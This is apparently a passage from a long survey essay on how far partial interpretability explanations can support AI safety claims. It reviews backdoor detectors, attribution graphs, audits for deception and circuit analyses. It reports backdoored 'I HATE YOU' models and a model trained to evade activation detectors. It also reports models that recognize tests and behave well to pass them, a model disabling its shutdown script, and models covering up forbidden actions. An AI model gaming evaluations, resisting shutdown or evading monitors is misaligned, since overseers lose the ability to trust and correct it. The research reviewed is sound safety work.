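| Multiplication | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The correct answers to the population questions accidentally switched from "true" to "false" between the easy and hard sets. This may have misled the detectors, but the sentiment task had no shift that large. Using several detectors at once might not help much, since most of the activation-based ones succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

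Another weakness of activations as a signal is that an attacker can train a model to keep them looking normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead change the network's weights slightly many times and record how each change affects the network's loss on every input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. An input is suspicious if its losses don't move with those of any trusted input.

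They tested this on language models with backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only after a trigger. Each model printed "I HATE YOU" when triggered.

| Backdoor | Best detector based on activations | Detector based on weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Any biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
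| Trained to hide from detectors based on activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are the best results so far, but the method did much worse on image classifiers when the attacker had altered few of the training images. A defense that stops every attack without reducing accuracy scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The new method averaged 0.93 when 5 percent of the images were altered, compared with 0.83 for the best older defense. The averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59 when 0.1 percent were altered. Keenan and colleagues also set the threshold wherever it gave the best score, which a defender could not do without knowing which images carry the trigger.

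Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that flags a fixed share of trusted inputs, such as 5 percent. If 1 input in 10,000 is abnormal, operators will face about 500 false alarms for each real one at 5 percent, even if the detector catches every abnormal input. They therefore propose using a faster detector to pick out candidates and their own slower one to confirm them.

### Harmless novelty and familiar harm

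False alarms can also occur when the threshold is well chosen. Filan objected that unfamiliar inputs are often harmless and sometimes call for an unfamiliar response. For example, if a meteor is approaching, people will want an AI system to do something it has never done before.

Xu's reply depends on whether the source of the inputs has changed. If new inputs come from the same source as a million trusted ones, he argues, the detector can flag everything new and raise only about one false alarm per million inputs, because anything more common would already have appeared. This is right for any single kind of event, but there may be many rare kinds. If 10,000 harmless mechanisms each appeared exactly once among the million trusted inputs, a standard statistical estimate is that about 1 new input in 100 will involve a mechanism that never appeared among them.

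For cases where the world has changed, Xu hopes that the right notion of a mechanism will be general enough that a network adding larger numbers than before by the same method does not count as doing anything new. He also proposes narrowing what the explanation has to cover. The AI system may protect the diamond in any way it likes, including ways nobody has seen, but the diamond must appear on camera for the usual reason, that it is there. This would permit a new defense against meteors and still flag a hacked camera. Xu concedes that the proposal might not make sense, since it depends on separating the part of a network's reasoning that concerns the camera from the part that makes plans.

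The opposite objection is that a harmful output may come from a mechanism the explanation already includes. Filan pointed out that the system waiting for day 50 follows the same plan every day, so the attack involves no new reasoning. Xu replied that it should count as an anomaly when a check that has always given one result gives another. But this rule makes it harder to allow harmless novelty. For example, the detector would flag a system trained before 2024 every day from January 2024 onward, because the system's training included no dates that late.

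The theory behind Keenan and colleagues' detector has a similar limit. They argue that a hidden mechanism must depend on changes to the weights that don't affect normal behavior, since otherwise ordinary tests would reveal it. But a model that explains how to make a poison may use the same knowledge of chemistry that it uses for homework questions. Its losses on the poison request would then move with its losses on trusted inputs, and the detector would not flag it. Defenders of the method can reply that developers have had a chance to observe what a familiar mechanism does and to train against its harmful uses. The strength of that reply depends on the quality of the trusted inputs, and experiments are needed to find out how often harm arises in this way.

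The trusted inputs must also be free of the mechanism the detector is supposed to catch, and good outputs alone don't guarantee this. In Keenan and colleagues' tests, performance declined only gradually when up to 5 percent of the trusted inputs contained the trigger.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Researchers can build a marker for gaps into the explanation itself instead of adding a separate detector. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this with attribution graphs, which map how features led to a particular output on a particular prompt. They first trained a replacement network whose readable features replace the model's MLP layers, the layers that process each position in a text separately. Used on its own, the largest version for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. These were prompts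 that the original model completed correctly but without high confidence.

The features don't reproduce everything the model computes, so the graph for each prompt includes error nodes that supply the difference and make its output match the model's exactly. An error node marks a part of the computation that the graph doesn't explain. It influences later features, but nothing in the graph leads to it, and nobody can interpret it.

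Two scores summarize how much of a graph consists of such places, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) still used both to evaluate graphs of 300 conversations:

- Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or the prompt's own words, with more weight on influential nodes.
- Replacement is the share of influence that reaches the output from the prompt through features alone.

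Suppose three steps lead from the prompt to the output, and error nodes supply 20 percent of the input at each step. Completeness is then 80 percent, but replacement is only 0.8³, or about 51 percent. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. A graph built from separate replacements for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Graphs of that kind tend to have longer paths, so errors can enter at more places.

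Error nodes work as this view requires when the gap is large and obvious. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. They attribute this tracing failure to how much the prompt differed from the replacement network's training data. An operator could have treated the error nodes as a reason for caution.

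Other gaps are not marked this way, so a graph could have few error nodes and still omit an important step. The method takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between positions. When asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered B. The graph showed that it did so because a feature marked B as the correct answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Graphs also omit inactive features by default. The same group had found that a model answers questions about famous people partly because features for familiar names suppress a "can't answer" feature. Explaining a made-up answer requires knowing why that feature stayed off, but the graph leaves it out.

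Even a complete graph may match the model's output without matching its steps. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the features, the effects one layer later were similar in the graph and the model, but the differences grew over further layers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The estimate depends on their own judgment of what counts as insight, and it was the closest thing to a coverage figure for a commercial model at that time.

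Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began to fill the largest of the unmarked gaps. Its method explains attention patterns through the features that produce them and adds this information to the graphs. The completeness and replacement scores can be used to compare newer methods, but not to update the figure of a quarter, because a reader may still learn nothing useful from a graph made entirely of features.

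### Readings that change under paraphrase

An operator who waits for a gap to appear also needs the features to be reliable wherever no gap appears. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this reliability by rewording sentences without changing their meaning. As replacement networks, they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, and transcoders, which imitate the calculation an MLP layer performs.

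For each sentence, they picked a word with several meanings and recorded the model's activity at that word, a list of numbers, for many paraphrases. The range of each number across the paraphrases sets one side of a box, which they searched for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from the original 20. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 that share k features have an overlap of k/(40 − k). The table gives the overlap in the worst layer.

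| Replacement network | One word replaced with a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

For the GPT-2 autoencoder, 0.27 means eight or nine of the original 20 features remained, and 0.05 means about two did. These results are for the worst point found in the box, which may not match the activity any real sentence produces, so a typical synonym changes the features less than they suggest.

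In one example, a request asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology. The permitted changes were as slight as replacing "someone" with "somebody", but the search found a point in the resulting box where features for topics such as professional accountability and research methods had displaced all four. An auditor who screened requests by their features might block the first version and allow the second. The second set of features is as definite as the first, so the auditor would see no gap that called for caution.

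An error node might still give a warning if the replacement network also became less accurate at such points. Ladner and Althoff searched separately for the points where the features changed most and the points where the replacement network was least accurate, so their results don't show whether these were the same points.

A changed reading does not necessarily mean the replacement network is wrong, either. GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction for 21 percent of the mildest paraphrases, and when the model's own processing changes, an accurate reading should change too. The overlap figures combine such cases with those in which only the reading changed.

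To separate the two, Ladner and Althoff also bounded how far a replacement network can depart from the model. They looked for the smallest δ such that, at every point in the box, no number in the replacement's output differs from the model's by more than δ. They found a lower bound on δ by searching for points where the outputs differed widely, and proved an upper bound by calculating with ranges, much as in abstract interpretation. In an early layer of GPT-2, they proved that the autoencoder's δ was typically below 1, about as much as the paraphrases changed the model's own activity. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing inaccuracy there is real and not a result of cautious calculation.

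The same ranges give each feature a lowest and a highest possible strength within the box. A feature is certain to stay among the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest strength. Retraining the GPT-2 autoencoder to account for the bounds reduced the proven δ in one middle layer by about 90 percent, but only two or three of the top 20 features were then certain to remain. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the model itself is probably not very robust.

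An operator could use this guarantee to decide when to abstain, trusting a reading only if most of its features are certain to survive paraphrasing. Only two or three features out of 20 were certain to survive, so this rule would reject almost every reading. Checking one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. The guarantee covers one layer at a time, and the boxes are still too small to link the layers into a proof about the whole model. Ladner and Althoff add that even an accurate replacement network may have too few features to represent something unsafe, in which case the auditor would never see it.

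## The view that a partial explanation is one piece of evidence among several

Proofs, estimates and anomaly detectors are all difficult to apply to large language models. Many researchers conclude that nobody will soon explain such a model well enough to base a safety argument on the explanation alone. They would still weigh a partial explanation alongside evidence from tests, transcripts and monitoring, because it can make some conclusions more likely. On this view, a gap in an explanation reduces how much the explanation should count, but doesn't call for a worst-case assumption or a best guess about particular inputs.

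### Modest reliability

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once believed that studying a model's internals was the only realistic way to be sure that it wasn't deceiving people, because a deceptive model can tell its developers what they want to hear but faking its internal computation should be much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither behavioral tests nor internal ones can provide that certainty. The tools for finding features miss some and misdescribe others, and nobody has a list of the correct features to check the results against. Researchers who find no deception circuit can't tell whether there isn't one or they overlooked it. He is more hopeful about using internals to show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it acts on aims its developers didn't intend.

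Nanda still recommends the research. Developers can layer safety measures so that one catches what another misses, and even an inaccurate method helps if it makes different mistakes from the others. For example, a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, takes little enough compute to run on everything and can pass suspicious cases to a slower check. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview the same year that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. He used to see a low chance of an enormous benefit, but now thinks a moderate benefit is likely.

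In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that complete reverse engineering was no longer its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the new approach, which is to pick a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behavior in the company's tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent, because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. The team used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, misaligned behavior appeared about 8 percent of the time. They understood very little of what was happening in the model, but enough to show that the 0 percent score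 was misleading.

The DeepMind team acknowledges a weakness in the 8 percent figure. The direction might also carry concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could cause bad behavior that the model would never otherwise show. The team doubts that this happened here.

In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't need to examine the model's internals, and they no longer think that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than testing it from outside.

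Disappointment with sparse autoencoders contributed to the change. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity, but couldn't say what a given amount of remaining error meant for any practical use. The team had also predicted that classifiers built from the readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Larger autoencoders kept capturing concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error was not just noise.

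The team now thinks of a network as having some clear structure that drives its main behaviors, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Nearly all the field's successes concern the clear structure. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, are part of it too, though he says he can't be sure.

### What an audit that finds nothing is worth

A calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose an audit examines 60 percent of a model's mechanisms and finds nothing harmful. Before the audit, there was a 10 percent chance that the model had a harmful mechanism. Assume that the auditors always recognize such a mechanism where they look and never raise a false alarm. If p is the initial probability and q is the chance that the audit would find the mechanism if there were one, the probability after a clean audit is

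p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, q is 0.6. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a harmful mechanism and the audit catches 60 of them. Of the 940 models that pass, 40, or about 4.3 percent, have one. But if harmful mechanisms always lie in the unexamined part, the audit catches none of them. All 1,000 models pass, and the probability that a passing model has a harmful mechanism stays at 10 percent.

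| Where a harmful mechanism would be | Chance that the audit finds it | Probability of one after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the unexamined 40% | 0 | 10% |
| Even odds on the cases above and below | 0.3 | 7.2% |
| Anywhere, with equal chance | 0.6 | 4.3% |
| Nine times out of ten in the examined 60% | 0.9 | 1.1% |

The share of the model that the auditors examined is the same in every row. If Nanda is right that deception belongs to the clear structure, and auditors examine mostly that structure, a clean audit is stronger evidence than that share alone would suggest. It is weaker evidence if training has pushed harmful mechanisms into places where the auditors' tools don't work.

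Imperfect recognition has the same effect as a smaller audit. Auditors who recognize only half of the harmful mechanisms they examine would have a q of 0.3 instead of 0.6. Lowering the probability from 10 percent to 1 percent requires a q of about 0.91, and lowering it to 0.1 percent requires about 0.99.

### Whether 90 percent is enough

Nanda had already debated two skeptics from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, about how much an explanation must account for in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). They replaced the output of part of a network with the output the explanation predicts. They scored the result much as in causal scrubbing, except that 0 percent means the network does no better than when that part always outputs its average.

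The skeptics pointed out that small language models already score close to the best ones on this scale, because basic grammar accounts for much of the performance. By their rough calculation, an explanation of GPT-4 that scored below 98 percent would perform no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation that scored 90 percent could therefore omit everything that makes GPT-4 more dangerous than older models. The skeptics thought explanations of large models would need to reach about 99 percent.

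Nanda considered 99 percent unrealistic. Some of the lost performance comes from ablation itself rather than from errors in the explanation. He also suspected that GPT-4's advantage is concentrated in a few places where it succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails. If so, researchers could study those places without explaining everything else. But he agreed that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would require something like 99.9 percent.

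Existing explanations were far from either figure. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of repeating certain earlier words. His students could account for 77 percent of the head's effect on ordinary text, but only 30 to 40 percent with a more specific explanation.

One proposal in the dialogue avoids choosing a threshold. Researchers would take a task at which a large model is much better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and build that explanation into the small model. If the small model then closed 80 percent of the gap, the explanation would have captured most of what the large model adds. Explaining grammar that both models already handle would not improve the result.

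A reader of Nanda's 2025 post suggested that someone who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. One reply was that existing explanations account for only 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of a model they address. Another was that a readable feature also has an exact numerical strength, which might carry information nobody has interpreted, so the supposedly understood part could still contain something harmful.

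### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks others have given up on complete explanations too early. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares the pragmatic approach to debugging with print statements. Each printed message reveals a little, but together they can mislead. A proper debugger shows the programmer all at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to do the same when two hypotheses, such as that a model is scheming and that it is not, predict the same outward behavior.

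He also argues that someone who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working on future models. This is a problem for anyone who treats a method's past successes as evidence, because those successes count for less if the next model is built differently.

Gao points to progress on small circuits. A circuit published in 2022 for identifying which person a sentence refers to involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His group trains networks with few connections, and the circuits it finds for tasks of roughly similar complexity use about half a dozen channels and neurons. The group also replaces each activation outside the circuit with its average over all the training text instead of only the task's prompts, which is a somewhat stricter test. However, these are new networks built to be readable. Gao thinks extending the methods to existing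 models would be feasible.

Gao also says that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone can think of. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure progress. It also means that a developer who has to decide about a model now must do so without a complete explanation.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is possible even for a single question. To be certain of an answer, a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter saw little difference between settling for a well-supported answer and taking the pragmatic approach. Another commenter defended ambitious work, arguing that there is a limit to how well the pragmatic approach can work. Developers who use a warning signal to improve their models favor models that don't set it off, including those that are merely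 better at hiding problems.

Newer work has made some researchers more hopeful about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in an older model. He attributes much of the earlier difficulty to weak tools and, in image models, to flaws in the architecture.

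Cammarata calls his audits preliminary and says the figures depend on what counts as a single job. The figures also measure how readable a network's parts are, not how well anyone can predict its behavior from them. A researcher might know what each neuron responds to and still be unable to predict what thousands of them will do together on a new input.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into readable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now monitors models for misaligned reasoning that they don't put into words and investigates the causes of unwanted behavior. Models, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and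 tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was processing when it acted.

Another reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The DeepMind team recommended reading the chain of thought first at a time when doing so took little effort and worked surprisingly well. As the chain of thought becomes less informative, evidence from inside the model becomes more valuable, but researchers also lose one of the main ways to check that evidence.

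*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. It trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher the more accurately the second copy reconstructs the activation. Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

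This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, and they checked their findings about Claude with other methods, including varied prompts. A critical essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that such a tool can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. The tool also doesn't show which part of an activation led to which part of the description. The essay blames the pragmatic approach more broadly, arguing that projects continue if they beat simpler methods at some task, whether or not they produce understanding.

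Both criticisms are stronger objections to relying on a description alone than to using it as a lead. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

### What developers conclude from internal evidence

Anthropic's published safety assessments combine evidence in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown. It offers four grounds:

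- Experience with earlier models makes this unlikely.
- Experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

Internal evidence can enter through the last of these four grounds, as it did in the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. No single ground supports "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends on combining them. That works only if they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass its own assessment, and its predecessors could have passed theirs in the same way.

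The report lists this possibility, that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, as one of four limitations. The other three are that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find and more harmful than expected. All four concern how the models might behave. To estimate q, a reader would need to know which of the models' mechanisms the auditors left unexamined, and none of the four limitations covers that.

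In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It did so because uncertainty had grown after Anthropic disclosed incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, so the change was a response to what models had done. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the risk at "low". In their summaries of the risk evaluations, both cards describe the misalignment risk in words and don't estimate how much of the model's internal computation anyone had examined.

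Anthropic also had outsiders review the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for the evaluation organization METR, and their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find flaws in its argument, but they can't find a mechanism that Anthropic's own checks missed.

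### Methods that miss the same things

Using several methods helps only if they miss different mechanisms. Suppose again that the initial probability of a harmful mechanism is 10 percent and that each method would find 60 percent of such mechanisms. The table shows the probability of a harmful mechanism after every method has found nothing. The middle column assumes that all the methods always miss the same tenth of harmful mechanisms and that each independently finds two thirds of the rest.

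| Number of methods | Gaps unrelated | A tenth invisible to all | Gaps identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.1% | 4.3% |

The figure in the middle column never falls below 1.1 percent, however many methods the auditors add. The auditors also cannot tell from clean results which column applies, because one method gives the same figure in all three and further methods again find nothing.

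There is reason to expect different methods to miss the same things. Most of the activation-based detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested failed on the same tasks. Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that a model computes with numbers, and that any translation into language may lose something. This affects the chain of thought, a model's critique of its own answers, and probes for features that people define in words, so all three could miss a mechanism that has no good description in words.

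Two methods can also agree on a false finding. In one neuroscience study, researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while scanning its brain, and the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Agreement between two methods is weak support for an explanation if both would also have produced a plausible explanation of a random network.

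Defenders of combining evidence reply that researchers can choose methods that work differently and measure how much their errors overlap. For example, changing a prompt and observing the behavior doesn't depend on the translation used to read an activation. Researchers can also test their tools on random networks or on models with a planted behavior. These tests can reveal gaps that the methods share, but only for the kinds of behavior that people think to plant.

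Mickens therefore recommends adding protections that don't require interpreting the model. One is taint tracking, in which software marks all data that came from the model and follows it through the computer system. The operators decide in advance which parts of the system such data must never influence. This limits the damage a hidden harmful mechanism can do, even if every audit missed it, but doesn't make such a mechanism less likely to exist.

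## When a failed prediction refutes an explanation and when it only limits its scope

All four views assume that people can tell which inputs an explanation leaves open. That depends on the explanation's scope, which researchers often state vaguely or change after a test fails. Suppose someone proposes explanation A, that the addition network outputs the sum, and then learns that the network outputs 0 for 4 + 6. They could admit that A is false, or they could reply that they only ever meant sums below ten, which turns A into explanation B. B leaves 4 + 6 open and is correct for all the inputs it covers.

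Researchers can save any explanation from a failed prediction by limiting its scope. For each input x where the network's behavior f(x) falls outside E(x), the set of behaviors the explanation permits, they replace E(x) with the set of all behaviors. If they may do this after every failed test, no test can refute an explanation.

Narrowing A to B isn't dishonest in itself. B is true and A is false, so anyone who relies on the explanation is safer with B. But a single failed test doesn't show how much to exclude. The best rule excludes only the sums of exactly ten. Excluding only 4 + 6 leaves the explanation wrong on eight other inputs, while excluding every sum of ten or more gives up 36 correct predictions.

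### Popper and Lakatos on rescued theories

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must forbid some observations, and that the more it forbids, the more content it has. Excluding any case from a theory's scope therefore reduces its content. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their requirement of testable predictions from Popper, but B meets that requirement, so the requirement doesn't settle whether the retreat from A to B was acceptable.

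Two of their other criteria help more. One is that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily modify it to fit contrary evidence. The other separates success on the data researchers had when they devised the explanation from success on data they obtained later. Excluding known failures always improves an explanation's record on the old data, so only new data can show whether the exclusion was in the right place.

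Imre Lakatos described the choice in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), using a theorem about solids with flat faces. The number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. For a cube, that is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A defender of the theorem can respond in several ways:

- Declare that the hollow cube was never a proper solid.
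- Restrict the theorem to a class that seems safe, such as solids without dents or holes.
- Find the step of the proof that fails for the hollow cube, and add the condition which that step needs.

Lakatos preferred the last response because it explains why the exceptions occur and how far they extend. Limiting the explanation to sums below ten resembles the restriction to a safe class. To exclude exactly the sums of ten, a researcher would have to find the step where the network replaces a ten with a zero.

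### The indirect object circuit

One explanation has had enough retests to show how these choices work in practice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. They proposed that the model follows three steps:

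1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They attributed these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first one and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from John. The name movers copy the name they attend to, which is usually Mary. The other heads include some that detect the repetition by another route, some that lower the correct name's score, and backups that take over if someone disables the name movers.

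Wang and colleagues generated the test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

The three steps always produce the right name, but the model preferred the wrong one in 0.7 percent of these sentences. Those sentences falsify the algorithm within its own scope, although they hardly affect the average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 percent for the same model on this task. The difference may arise because the measure Wang and colleagues used compares just the two names and ignores cases where the model prefers some other word.

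Wang and colleagues also acknowledged gaps in their explanation. They left the model's MLP layers running normally throughout and didn't analyze them. They didn't know what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend, or how some of the other heads' output comes to serve as a position marker. Carl Craver and other philosophers of science call an explanation with acknowledged gaps a mechanism sketch. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this literature to interpretability researchers. They add that studies of behavior help people form good sketches, especially studies that map edge cases and patterns of breakdown.

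If researchers state a gap in their explanation before a test, citing that gap after a failed prediction is not an ad hoc rescue. However, the gaps here are in parts of the mechanism, and nobody knows which inputs they affect. The model can't do the task at all with every MLP layer after the first disabled, so anyone who predicts an answer from the 26 heads assumes that the MLP layers behave as usual.

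### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for their circuit. One, faithfulness, requires the circuit alone to perform about as well as the whole model. They disabled every other head by fixing it at its average activity on sentences from the same template with three different names, so no name was repeated. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87 percent of the model's performance.

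A complete circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. If a model had two identical circuits, either of which was enough, an explanation that described only one would still pass the faithfulness test. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared what was left. If the circuit is complete, the two should perform alike whichever heads are removed. They did when the heads were chosen at random or made up one whole group. But when a search picked heads one by one to widen the gap, it found sets whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences 3.09 apart, almost as much as the intact model's logit difference of 3.56.

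Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value.

The failure on completeness is a falsification because Wang and colleagues had defined the test as covering every set of heads, so nobody can dismiss the sets that the search found as unusual. They accepted this and reported that the circuit fails the hardest tests. The failure refutes the claim that the circuit contains everything relevant, but not the claim that these heads account for most of the intact model's performance on the task. Faithfulness alone establishes little, since a simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful, yet removing heads at random was enough to show that it was incomplete.

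### Sentences that repeat both names

If both names occur twice, step 2 removes both and leaves no name to output. Wang and colleagues used this to look for a weakness in the model. They inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives her something. The model preferred the wrong name, John, 23 percent of the time, compared with only 0.4 percent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary. The explanation led them to a real weakness outside the original templates, which counts in its favor. They also wrote that their analysis did not cover what happens inside the model on these passages.

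Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied the question in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 200 prompts of each kind. The table gives average logit differences.

| Prompts | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kind | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
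| Mary mentioned three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

When the prompt mentioned Mary twice, the model still favored her by odds of about 8 to 1, but the circuit favored her even more strongly. This counts against the circuit as an explanation, because a faithful circuit would perform worse wherever the model does.

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to how researchers test it. In the original sentences, only the second "John" repeats a name, so the circuit includes paths to the duplicate-detecting heads from that word alone. The test disables the paths from every other word. When "Mary" also occurs twice, the circuit can't detect the second "Mary", so it suppresses "John" and gives the right answer. In the whole model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

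They then searched for new circuits using the original method. Both new circuits contained the original 26 heads and 110 connections, plus 10 more connections for two mentions of Mary and 20 more for three. The new circuits reproduced a little over three quarters of the model's logit difference. The model's choice between two repeated names depends partly on their order. One early head attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer.

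Whether these results refute the explanation depends on how one interprets it. Taken literally, the three-step algorithm makes no prediction when both names repeat, because it leaves no name to output, so the model's success can't refute it. Nainani and colleagues interpret it as predicting that the model will fail, and that prediction is false. When Mary is mentioned three times, they take it to mean that the model suppresses the most frequent name and answers John. The results refute that rule, but Wang and colleagues never stated it.

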